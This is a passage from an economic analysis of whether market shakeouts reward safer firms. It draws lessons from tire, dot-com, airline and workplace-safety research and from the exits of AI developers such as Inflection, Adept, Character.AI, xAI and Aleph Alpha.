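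Some safety work has the same economics as the company research Klepper described. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million, so the cost per user falls as the developer grows. A filter that checks every request doesn't offer the same savings, because its total cost rises with use. Even when safety work does get cheaper per user, it gives a large developer an advantage only if it lowers the developer's other costs or brings in customers.

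Not every new industry goes this way. In his slides, Klepper calls cars, tires, televisions and penicillin "extreme cases" and lists lasers as an exception. The number of laser makers rose for about 35 years before it fell. Lasers come in many types for different users, so a discovery about one type may be of little use to a firm that sells another.

Economists disagree about how common shakeouts are. *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006) says that most industries have one, but *Industry Shakeouts after an Innovation Breakthrough* (2024), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that they are the exception after breakthroughs in the United States. The Census Bureau paper has the advantage of covering the whole economy instead of a list of famous products. It suggests that the findings differ because most recent breakthroughs came in industries where large firms have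 little cost advantage. Training the most advanced AI models is so expensive that AI probably resembles the car industry more than those industries.

### One machine or many improvements

*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) traces the tire shakeout to a single invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916, which mixed rubber with chemicals. In their model, a new technology raises the size at which a firm is most efficient. Firms enter hoping to master it. Those that succeed expand and drive the price down, and those that fail leave. Car sales did not seem to explain the shakeout, and no other invention appeared to have raised the efficient size of a tire maker enough.

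If Klepper is right, today's largest AI developers are already the likeliest survivors, and their advantage will grow. If shakeouts instead come from single inventions, a new training method could suddenly change which developers lead, and those that failed to master it would go under whatever their size.

Buenstorf and Klepper used patents to test whether the Banbury mixer explains the shakeout. If the mixer had set off a wave of difficult innovation, tire makers should have been patenting related improvements around the time the shakeout began. In a list of more than 12,000 American tire patents, only 17 from 1916 to 1928 referred to Banbury, and 15 of those were for Fernley Banbury's own inventions. His employer sold the mixer to any tire maker that wanted one and helped install it, so it is hard to see why so many would have failed to master it.

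Patents are an imperfect guide here, because a machine that is easy to run may need no further patents and still ruin a firm that sells too few tires to keep it running. But Buenstorf and Klepper also cite industry studies that found the leading tire makers had grown far larger than efficient production required, which is a problem for any theory that relies on factory size. Klepper had a stake in the result, since he was testing a rival to his own theory.

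Tire makers' patents on production methods had been rising since about 1910, more than a decade before the number of firms peaked. This timing counts against another popular idea, that a shakeout begins when an industry settles on a standard design and firms turn from improving the product to improving how they make it.

Buenstorf and Klepper attribute the tire industry's shakeout mainly to the cord tire. Older tires contained woven cloth, whose threads rubbed together and heated up. A cord tire used strong parallel threads, so it ran cooler, lasted longer and was less likely to blow out. In 1917 only ten firms made cord tires, which had a tenth of the market, and nobody was sure they would catch on. Because of this uncertainty, some established firms were slow to switch, which gave newcomers an opening, and 249 firms entered the industry between 1917 and 1922. Then Firestone found a better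 way to make rubber stick to the cords, which led to a wider, softer tire that turned out to last much longer. By 1925 nearly every tire sold was a cord tire.

Of the 162 firms followed from 1920, the 122 that already made cord tires had an annual exit rate 52 percent lower than the others. Among firms that had entered after 1917, the rate was 40 percent lower for cord tire makers. This counts against the idea that the shakeout happened only because too many people had tried their luck at once, since a firm's technology should then have made no difference.

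### What these studies say about safety

The cord tire is the closest example in this research to a safer product, and the firms that made it did last longer. But it was also better in nearly every other way, so the data can't show whether drivers bought it to avoid high-speed blowouts or to replace their tires less often. The person at risk was also usually the customer, which may not be true of the worst AI harms.

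Making the better tire, the cord tire, did not save most of the firms that made it. Of the 162 firms, 128 eventually exited. Even if these included all 40 firms that didn't make cord tires, at least 88 of the 122 cord makers, or 72 percent, also exited. Size mattered a lot among the cord makers, where the largest firms had an exit rate 43 percent below that of the smallest. It hardly mattered among the other firms. So the better tire helped large firms more than small ones, and small firms that made it were still likely to exit.

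Airlines offer another near miss. Jovanovic and Tse think firms often leave an industry when their equipment needs replacing, since that is when staying in becomes expensive. To check this, they compared the ages of aircraft and found that the planes of American airlines about to exit averaged 17 years old, against about 10 for the survivors. It is tempting to read this as the market weeding out dangerous airlines. But an old plane isn't necessarily a dangerous one, and an airline that is running out of money will put off buying new planes, so the old fleet may be a symptom of failure and not its cause. (AI developers have to replace their chips far more often than airlines replace planes, so if the theory is right they will face the decision to stay or leave every few years.)

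None of these studies measured product safety, so they don't show whether safer firms were more likely to survive. They show selection on timing, experience, size and innovation. A shakeout that selects for these traits could also favor either care or carelessness through hitchhiking, depending on which was more common among the early and innovative developers.

### What money did for the dot-coms

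The internet companies of the late 1990s look like a better comparison for AI, because they too raised large sums before anyone knew how they would make a profit. Rovenpor's *Explaining the E-Commerce Shakeout* reports that almost 800 of them closed in 2000 and 2001, and attributes the closures to poor planning, inexperienced managers, scarce resources and competition. But a list of failures can't show what the market selected for, because plenty of the survivors may also have had inexperienced managers.

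*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) drew its sample from business proposals that start-ups sent to a single venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002, most of which the firm did not fund. The sample was the 788 internet businesses that had launched a website with something to sell. Based on archived web pages and news searches, about 48 percent of them were still offering their service in 2004. The 788 businesses' average exit rate of 14 percent a year was no worse than that of early car makers (15 percent in the 1900s) or television makers (15 percent in the early 1950s).

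About 41 percent of the businesses had raised private funding, including 14 percent that had venture capital. Surprisingly, neither having funding nor the amount raised was reliably related to survival. Of the 138 that raised at least $3 million, exactly half closed, about the same share as in the whole sample.

The estimate for the amount of funding is fairly precise. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that ten times as much funding was associated with an exit rate between 20 percent lower and 13 percent higher. The study's estimate for venture capital is much less precise. Businesses with venture capital closed at a 23 percent lower rate than those without it, but the margin of error runs from about 50 percent lower to nearly 20 percent higher.

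This counts against the view that survival depends on cash. Investors presumably also picked the more promising businesses, so the funded ones should have lasted longer even if the money itself had no effect.

The most likely explanation is that the businesses spent the money they raised. Investors at the time favored a strategy called "Get Big Fast," in which a company spent heavily on growth to scare off competitors and worried about profit later. Goldfarb recalled in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust* (2006) that "everyone did what the other guy was doing." The study measured how much each business raised, not how many months it could pay its bills, so it contradicts the simple claim that rich firms survive but does little to undermine the gambler's ruin version. Investors may also have shut down some businesses that could have given their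 founders a decent living but would never have repaid a large investment.

The sample has gaps that matter for AI:

- It leaves out businesses that never launched, about a fifth of the internet proposals. Money may have decided which ones got that far.
- It leaves out start-ups that never approached this investor, although a comparison of the venture-funded businesses with others of their kind found few differences.
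- It counts 57 businesses that other companies bought as survivors. If they were exits, the survival rate would drop from 48 to about 40 percent.

Staying in business also cost dot-coms much less than it costs AI developers. A small internet business could lay off most of its staff, keep its website running and still count as a survivor. An AI developer can make similar cuts by giving up model training, but then it is no longer a developer. For that reason alone, cash probably matters more in AI than it did for the dot-coms.

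### Sudden crashes

The car and tire shakeouts lasted decades, so the larger and more innovative firms had time to outcompete the others. A financial crash gives firms much less time and may close good and bad ones alike.

According to the Cato Institute's *Do Financial Crises Cleanse the Banking Industry*, earlier studies tend to find that recessions remove firms that have failed to keep up with innovation, whereas in financial shocks firms fail regardless of how productive they are.

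Indonesia is one of the clearer cases. *Do Crises Catalyze Creative Destruction?*, by Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers, uses a census of Indonesian manufacturers from 1991 to 2001, a period that includes the East Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. More productive firms were normally more likely to survive, but the crisis weakened that link and drove some relatively productive firms out of business. The paper finds that neither changes in loan conditions nor political connections to the Suharto regime explained this. The link weakened more in provinces where minimum wages fell less, so labor costs may be part of the explanation. This makes the finding harder to apply to AI, where the worry is that investors will stop funding developers.

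Goldfarb and colleagues offer a theory of how that could happen. In their model, venture capitalists can see what their rivals invest in but not what their rivals know. After a few similar bets in a row, each venture capitalist starts to ignore its own doubts and follow the others. The venture capitalists' own investors learn the results only later and can't tell a large gamble from a modest project. When the large gambles fail, these investors worry that their money will go into more gambles, so they may stop supplying it altogether. Start-ups with sensible plans then lose their funding along with the rest. An AI developer whose main virtue is caution could lose funding in the same way, since outsiders can't easily see caution.

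The dot-com figures don't show a mass wave of exits, even though the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell from 5,132 in March 2000 to 1,185 in September 2002. Exit rates jumped in 2000 for businesses of every age, but they stayed between 6 and 15 percent a year through 2003 and were highest in 2004, at 19 percent. Many of these businesses had never had outside money, so they had no such funding to lose. The researchers had to assign random exit dates to 63 businesses, which would smooth out any spike.

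Sudden financial shocks probably select less on quality than slow shakeouts do. Mass extinctions similarly weakened the protection that a wide geographic range gave marine animals. The evidence on shakeouts is thin because it comes from comparing different industries, with productivity as the measure of quality. For AI, it would be sensible to analyze exits that follow a funding crash separately from other exits.

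## Whether safer firms last longer in other industries

Governments and insurers count injuries to workers, so research on workplace safety can compare safer firms with less safe ones, which the studies of past shakeouts cannot do. The people hurt are usually not the firm's customers, which is also true of the worst AI harms.

### A hundred thousand employers in Oregon

The largest study, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020), followed more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years and found that unsafe employers lasted longer. Most of the team had expected the opposite because a safe workplace should attract and keep good staff, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*.

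The researchers measured safety by disabling claims, which workers file when an injury keeps them off work for at least three days or seems likely to disable them permanently. Employers find it harder to hide injuries this serious. The researchers counted an organization as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner, although a sale would end an AI developer as an independent company.

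Employers with claims survived up to 56 percent longer than those without. The headline of a 2020 University College Dublin press release gives a smaller figure, a 20 percent higher risk of failure for safe employers. The advantage of having claims was greatest for older and larger employers. Among those with more than 100 workers, employers with claims survived longer unless the claims exceeded about $9 million in a quarter, which hardly any employer would reach. Employers with fewer than 30 workers gained little or nothing from having claims. High claims costs were more likely to hurt young, small or fast-growing employers.

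A simple comparison of this kind would be misleading, because firms that last longer have more time to collect claims. Suppose every firm has a 10 percent chance of closing each year and, independently, a 10 percent chance of a serious injury. Injuries then have no effect on survival, yet firms with at least one injury last 14.3 years on average, while those with none last 5.3. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because a firm has to stay in business until its first injury to join the injured group.

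The standard remedy is to update each firm's injury record over time and test whether firms with injuries so far are more likely to survive the next period than other firms of the same age. Pagell and colleagues cite guides to this type of analysis, and their $9 million threshold is a quarterly figure, so they probably tracked claims over time.

Size causes a similar problem. If each worker has a 1 percent chance of a disabling injury in a year, a firm with 20 workers has an 18 percent chance of at least one claim, and a firm with 200 has an 87 percent chance. Larger firms also tend to last longer for reasons other than safety. The researchers compared firms of similar size and tried to account for industry, calendar time, turnover, growth and output per worker. But they sometimes had to use stand-ins for these traits, so some doubt remains. A firm that is winding down gives its staff less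 work and so fewer chances to get hurt, which could make failing firms look safe. Workers who fear for their jobs may also avoid filing claims.

New businesses in British Columbia showed the opposite pattern. Among 53,913 that registered in the 1990s, those that failed in their second year had 9.71 injuries per 100 person-years of work, while those that lasted more than five years had 3.89 in their first year. The two results may be compatible, since Oregon's smallest employers gained little from having claims. Still, the difference makes it risky to apply Oregon's average to AI developers, some of which are young and growing fast.

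### California's random inspections

An experiment can avoid many of these problems. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region as an inspected one, and as close to it in size as possible.

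Choosing firms at random matters because inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint. Firms inspected for those reasons would have more injuries to begin with, and their injuries would tend to fall afterward even if the inspectors did nothing, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a more normal one. Random choice is also unrelated to a firm's wealth or the quality of its managers, so those traits can't create a misleading link between safety and survival.

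The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can look like a rise in injuries. Levine's 2012 testimony to Congress gives these results:

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Injuries | 9.4% lower in inspected firms |
| Cost of injury claims | 26% lower in inspected firms |
| Firms that did not survive to 2006 | 4.4% of inspected firms, 5.6% of the others |
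| Employment | 2.7% higher in inspected firms (margin of error: 0.5% lower to 5.8% higher) |
| Sales | 0.2% higher in inspected firms (margin of error: 8.4% lower to 8.8% higher) |

The differences in survival, employment and sales were small enough to be due to chance. The inspected firms competed with firms that had not been inspected, so a heavy burden from safety rules should have slowed their growth.

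But the experiment doesn't refute the Oregon study. The percentages imply that about 18 inspected firms and 23 others failed. By a rough calculation, the margin of error runs from a failure rate 4.2 percentage points lower among inspected firms to one 1.8 points higher. If safety raised the risk of failure by 20 percent, as in the Dublin headline, the rate would rise from 5.6 to 6.7 percent. That 1.1-point rise is well within the margin, and detecting it reliably would take about 7,000 firms in each group. The inspections also cut injuries by less than a tenth, so any effect on survival would probably be smaller still.

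The firms were also small, averaging 34 workers. In Oregon, employers of about that size or smaller had little to gain from being unsafe. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The experiment shows that small firms can survive modest safety improvements enforced by a regulator. The Oregon study suggests that large firms can save money by neglecting safety, but its evidence on cause and effect is weaker.

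Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. Most of that is an allowance for indirect costs, such as lost production and training replacements, based on a survey of business executives. The drop in insurance claims alone was worth about $33,000. If the larger figures are right, many firms were passing up safety measures that would have paid for themselves, and adopted them only after an inspection.

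The two teams also disagree about how long the benefits last. An INFORMS press release on the Oregon study, *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail*, describes the effect of inspections as short-term. In California, the decline in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

### When money trouble comes first

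Safety and survival can also be linked because a firm's finances affect its safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. It used each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, to predict its accidents in the following year. Because the margins were measured before the accidents, it is less likely that the accidents caused the low profits.

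In Rose's basic analysis, an airline whose profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had an expected accident rate 7.4 percent lower. For an airline with a typical 1980s rate, that is a drop from 3.42 accidents per million departures to 3.17. The margin of error just includes no effect. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. That counts against the idea that some airlines simply have managers who are good at both making money and avoiding crashes.

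The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, where a fall of 10 points in the margin went with roughly 23 to 32 percent more accidents. The margin had no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines. Rose suggested that these airlines may have faced closer scrutiny from regulators or found it easier to borrow. An AI developer with a rich parent company could similarly keep paying for safety through a bad year, while an independent one might have to cut back.

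A firm's safety may depend less on how poor it is than on how close it is to a financial target. BYU describes a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) similarly found that workplace injury rates were higher in firms that just met or barely beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than in firms that missed them or beat them comfortably.

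The difference was 10 to 15 percent, according to EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?* Firms that just met their forecasts had cut spending on things like training and maintenance, and had given their workers more to do. They had a strong motive to avoid falling short. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22 percent after it missed by one penny. A firm just short of its target can reach it with a small cut, so it has more to gain from trying than a firm far below.

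Ownership may matter for the same reason. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety got worse in American coal mines under publicly traded companies, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. AI developers that list their shares will come under similar pressure.

If firms in trouble cut safety before they close, that could explain part of the pattern in British Columbia. It can't explain the Oregon result, because it would link poor safety to earlier failure, and unsafe firms in Oregon lasted longer. If it also happened in Oregon, neglecting safety helped firms survive more than the study found.

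### What a recall costs

Product safety is closer to the case of an AI model that harms its users. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied how share prices changed when companies recalled drugs and cars. Shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products, about 12 times as much by one later summary. Much of the loss beyond the direct cost could be the value of lost trust, the penalty that Klein and Leffler's theory relies on.

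Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) challenged this result. They reexamined the car recalls and found little evidence that recalls significantly lowered the companies' share prices. When a few large companies announce many recalls, the effect of each recall is hard to isolate, because other news about a company often comes out in the same few days.

Even a large average loss to shareholders may not deter managers. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) considers what shareholder losses imply under various assumptions about how managers think. A manager who expects a fault to stay hidden, or expects to leave the company before it surfaces, has little reason to worry about the share price after a recall.

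A recall is also an ambiguous sign of carelessness, since a manufacturer that looks hard for faults will find more of them. If investors punish every recall, they may punish honest reporting as well as bad design. Rose saw the same problem in reports of minor airline incidents, because safety-conscious airlines may report more of them. An AI developer that publishes its own incidents runs the same risk. A fall in share price is also unlikely, by itself, to force a large company out of the market.

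### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet is a famous case of a pioneer losing its lead because of accidents. In May 1952 this British plane became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, six years before Boeing's 707. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Its operator, BOAC, stopped flying Comets but resumed in March. Two weeks later another broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the plane's certificate to fly.

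Engineers then put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal tore. Repeated flights had weakened it, which is called metal fatigue. A redesigned Comet carried passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, but the 707 followed about three weeks later and could carry more people farther. De Havilland and its successor built 114 Comets, while Boeing sold more than 800 airliners of the 707 family.

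De Havilland lost its lead because of its safety record, so to a large extent the market did punish an unsafe product. The harm was obvious, investigators traced it to one design within months, and airlines could keep flying propeller planes until something better came along. But this is not a clear case of a careless firm losing to careful ones, because de Havilland had invested in safety and tested the cabin for fatigue. However, before the fatigue test it had put the test section under much higher pressure, which strengthened the metal and made the design look more durable than it was.

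Boeing and Douglas could also use what investigators had learned from de Havilland's crashes without suffering such crashes themselves. The first AI developer to have a new type of accident could be at the same disadvantage, whether or not it was less careful than its rivals. De Havilland survived the crashes and remained independent until 1960, when Hawker Siddeley bought it while the government was pressing British aircraft makers to merge.

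### Punishing the whole industry

Jarrell and Peltzman found that recalls also cost the shareholders of rival companies money. Customers may start to doubt every product of the same kind, and regulators may tighten the rules for everyone. These effects may outweigh what rivals gain by picking up the customers who leave the recalling company.

Selection favors careful firms only to the extent that a recall hurts the company at fault more than its rivals. If the company at fault loses 10 percent of its value and its careful rivals lose 4 percent, the rivals gain an advantage of only 6 percentage points.

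Nuclear power came closer to that extreme. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators imposed new requirements on reactors across the country, and shares in other utilities with nuclear plants fell. Building costs had already soared and utilities had been canceling orders for years, so it is hard to say how much the accident hurt the industry. The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, nearly went bankrupt but stayed independent until 2001.

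Punishment that falls on everyone can even favor careless firms. Suppose two AI developers each have $5 billion in cash, and one spends $500 million a year more on safety. After two years the careful one has $4 billion left, while the careless one still has $5 billion. If the careless one then causes an accident that costs each firm $4.5 billion in sales, the careful developer runs out of money and the careless one survives. The figures are invented, but the same could happen whenever safety spending has used up the reserves a firm needs to get through a crisis it did not cause.

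When a whole industry is punished for one firm's accident, its firms have a reason to watch one another. In late 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Such pressure can make an industry safer without driving any firm out. AI developers have a similar reason to care about their rivals' safety.

### Where safety paid

Buyers rewarded safety most clearly when they could see the harm, learn quickly which product had caused it, and buy something else. Airlines had this information about the Comet, but passengers usually have much less. Savage writes that safety is arguably the most important quality of air travel, and blames market failures for how rarely airlines compete on it openly. Customers of an Oregon employer would have had even less reason to act, because they lost nothing when a worker was injured and might never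 hear about it.

A business that uses an AI model to write code is more like an airline buying planes, because it notices serious faults and can switch to another developer. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be more like Oregon's injured workers, whose injuries did not harm their employers' customers.

Enforced rules can improve safety when buyers can't. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between profit pressure and injuries in heavily unionized industries, in firms with many government contracts, and in states where injuries raised workers' compensation costs more. In each case, someone other than the customer made carelessness more expensive or harder to get away with.

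Rules can make firms safer without making safety profitable in itself. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) studied American coal mines after regulators cited them for "flagrant" violations, which carried fines of up to $220,000 each. Injuries fell by 20 percent, but productivity fell by 6 percent, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Without the threat of a fine, a mine that made the same changes would have been at a disadvantage to mines that did not.

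## Which AI developers have failed or been absorbed, and why

At least five well-known AI developers exited between March 2024 and April 2026, counting those that lost the core of their team. None of the five publicly blamed the cost of making its models safe. One of them, Character.AI, later went bankrupt partly because of legal trouble over harm to its users, but by then it had stopped building its own large models.

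### Five exits

| Developer | Date | Kind of exit | Money raised | Stated cause | Known safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | March 2024 | Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff | About $1.5 billion | A move from a consumer chatbot to business customers | Signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments in 2023 |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon hired its chief executive and many of the team | About $415 million | Training its own large models would have meant more time spent on fundraising | Presented AI that operates ordinary software as a safer path to general AI |
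| Character.AI | August 2024 (bankrupt October 2026) | Google hired its founders, and it later gave up building its own large models | Nearly $200 million | For the bankruptcy: high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators | Announced a ban on chats for under-18s in October 2025 |
| xAI | February 2026 | Sale to SpaceX | $20 billion in its last round alone | Cheaper computing in space | Published a risk management framework in 2025 |
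| Aleph Alpha | April 2026 (announced) | Sale to Cohere, after leaving the race to build large models | More than $500 million announced in 2023, only part of it equity | Demand from governments and businesses for control over their AI | Work on ways to check that a model behaves as expected |

The table isn't complete. Databricks bought MosaicML for $1.3 billion in 2023, and the Chinese developer 01.AI gave up training very large models in early 2025. Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion, nearly failed. Its founder resigned as chief executive in March 2024 while the company was short of cash, and new investors rescued it three months later.

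Companies that only build on other developers' models belong in a separate group because they can start and fail on far less money. *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App* (Chen, 2026) describes the closure of Ollie, an assistant for families that advertised its privacy and raised $7.5 million, far too little to train a leading model. Its chief executive said competition from other assistants had kept it from growing fast enough to raise more. Relay, which automated office tasks, closed after OpenAI and Google built similar features into their own products, according to InternetUA's summary of a TechCrunch article.

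Ollie's chief executive blamed the competition, and there is no sign that protecting privacy slowed the company down. So Ollie doesn't clearly support the pessimistic view, even though it looks like a careful company that lost to richer rivals, as that view predicts.

### Computing power and better offers

Inflection and Adept left for much the same reason. Each was trying to train large models against rivals with far more money for computing power, and each got an offer from one of the richest companies in the world. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about six million monthly users but earned little. Microsoft hired the people who built it and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have diverted too much attention from its product to fundraising.

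Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, hiring away the founders and licensing the technology instead of buying the company (McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*). All three deals came within six months in 2024, when large technology companies were competing for the same few researchers. The deals are therefore closer to one event than to three independent ones.

xAI's exit is harder to classify, because Elon Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk's announcement of the merger concentrated on computing in space, which Musk expected to become the cheapest kind within two or three years. An xAI investor quoted by Semafor gave a less exciting reason. Google and OpenAI were dominating the consumer market and Anthropic the business market, so Musk "couldn't leave xAI alone."

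xAI doesn't seem to have urgently needed cash when SpaceX acquired it. Patience (2026), in *SpaceX Acquires xAI*, reports that xAI was burning $1 billion a month, and Asplund (2026), in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, notes that it had raised $20 billion the month before the merger. That round alone would have lasted 20 months at the same rate. The merger also gave xAI's investors a way to sell their shares, through SpaceX's planned stock market listing.

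xAI had a poor safety record by then. Some countries had recently blocked its chatbot, Grok, for producing sexualized deepfake images of women. The deal still valued the company at $250 billion. It would be a mistake to read much into that figure, since Musk was on both sides of the sale and an outside buyer might have offered much less. But the scandal plainly didn't stop xAI from finding a rich parent.

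Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, served the kind of customers who, on the hopeful view, will pay for trust. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) describes Aleph Alpha and Cohere as trusted suppliers to governments and regulated industries. Even so, The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that by the time of the deal the company had stopped competing to build large language models, and its founder had left.

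Aleph Alpha's customers may still have helped it get a decent price. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company said its relationships with public sector organizations were a major factor behind the merger. *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, from the newsletter hightechinvesting, cites a Handelsblatt report that Aleph Alpha's shareholders will get about 10 percent of the combined company. At the reported value of around $20 billion, their stake would be worth about $2 billion on paper. So customers' trust may have made Aleph Alpha worth buying without being enough for it to survive alone.

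### Did harm to users sink Character.AI?

Character.AI is the best candidate for a company that failed because its product was unsafe. It let people chat with invented characters, and several families sued it after their teenage children killed or harmed themselves. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

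In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, becoming the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Two days after the company's bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues," according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

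But the company's accounts suggest it would have been in trouble anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration to the court. From January to August 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits, or about $9.5 million a month. Its best month ever brought in $5.3 million. Even if every month had matched that record and the company had paid no legal fees, it would have lost about $50 million a year.

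Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, also concludes from the filings that legal costs contributed but the business was unsustainable even without them. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs.

The company had been vulnerable for some time before it failed, as Raup's heath hen was before it went extinct. Google hired the founders in August 2024, about two months before the first family sued. At some point afterward, the company cut costs by adapting models that other developers had released instead of building its own, so it was no longer strictly an AI developer when it went bankrupt.

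The monthly accounts may understate the role of safety, though. Many AI companies lose money and survive by raising more. Koebler points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised money, while Google and Meta can fund AI with advertising revenue. If the lawsuits frightened investors away from Character.AI, its safety record may have deprived it of the kind of funding that kept its rivals going. Weak revenue and the loss of the founders would also have deterred investors, and outsiders can't separate the effects of the three.

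OpenAI has also faced lawsuits from families over suicides, beginning in August 2025, and has kept raising money. The two companies differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that a developer with enough cash and customers can survive the kind of accusation that contributed to a weaker one's end.

Character.AI also made a change for safety that presumably lost it users and advertising revenue. Fortune (2025) reports that it limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, then stopped their chats altogether by November 25, 2025, at least partly because of questions from regulators. The phrase "regulatory engagement" in its court filing is the closest any of the five came to blaming the cost of safety. But the company was responding to harm that critics said had already happened, so its case is weak evidence of what happens to a developer that takes care from the start.

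Character.AI's chatbot may continue under a new owner after the company is gone. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the buyer as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid over $32 million for the platform and its models. Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. Together, the bids equal about 5 percent of the $1 billion at which investors valued Character.AI in 2023. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8.

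The new owner will not receive the accounts of users under 18, so the sale may remove some of the danger. The rest of the product will continue if the court approves. Bankruptcy wiped out most of the old company's value, but it doesn't guarantee that a safer chatbot will take its place.

### How little a few exits can prove

Suppose five of ten developers are less careful than the others, and three of the ten exit. Even if all three are less careful, this would not establish that the market punishes carelessness, because luck alone would produce the same result 8 percent of the time. Of the 120 ways to choose three developers from ten, 10 include only less careful ones. With four exits, all less careful, the figure is 5 out of 210, or 2.4 percent.

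A real effect would often not show up in such small numbers. Suppose each less careful developer is always twice as likely as each careful one to be the next to exit.

| | Care makes no difference | Less careful developers are twice as likely to go |
|---|---|---|
| Three exits, all less careful | 8% | 22% |
| Four exits, all less careful | 2.4% | 10% |

Even if carelessness doubled the risk, the perfect pattern would appear only about one time in five with three exits and one time in ten with four. Seeing it would favor the hopeful view over luck by less than three to one with three exits and about four to one with four, which is some evidence but shouldn't change anyone's mind by much.

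These figures also understate the chance of a fluke unless the analyst predicted the direction in advance. If the analyst would have been equally impressed had all the developers that exited been careful ones, the chances double, to 17 and 4.8 percent.

Deciding which developers count as careful is a bigger problem. Inflection signed safety commitments and built a chatbot meant to be kind, but there is no agreed way to tell whether it was more careful than the median developer. In the example with four exits, changing the label of one departed developer (and of one survivor, to keep the groups equal) leaves three less careful exits and one careful one. Luck would produce a result at least that lopsided 26 percent of the time, so one doubtful label is enough to undo what looked like good evidence.

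The developers that failed or were absorbed have mixed safety records. Character.AI and xAI were associated with well-publicized harms, but Inflection, Adept and Aleph Alpha had no comparable scandals. Those three had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so their clean records may partly reflect fewer opportunities to do harm. A fair test would also need the same information about surviving developers, some of which have bad safety records and enormous revenue.

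Companies' public explanations for their exits are weak evidence. A bankrupt company has reason to blame lawyers and regulators even if its business was bad, and a company selling itself has reason to promote the merged company's prospects. A developer that lost customers because it was too cautious might not say so either, since that would upset its safety researchers and investors.

### The fall in AI shares

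All five exits happened while investors were investing heavily in AI, but that may be changing. In late October 2026, investors reacted badly to results from several large technology companies. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent in one day and Intel's fell 29 percent the next.

The worst day came on November 5. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq composite index fell 5.5 percent, to 11.9 percent below the record it had set in October. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) gives these figures for the same day:

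- Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 9 percent, and its rival AMD fell 15 percent.
- CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 percent, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record.
- An index of chip companies fell as much as 11.2 percent, to its lowest level in more than six months.

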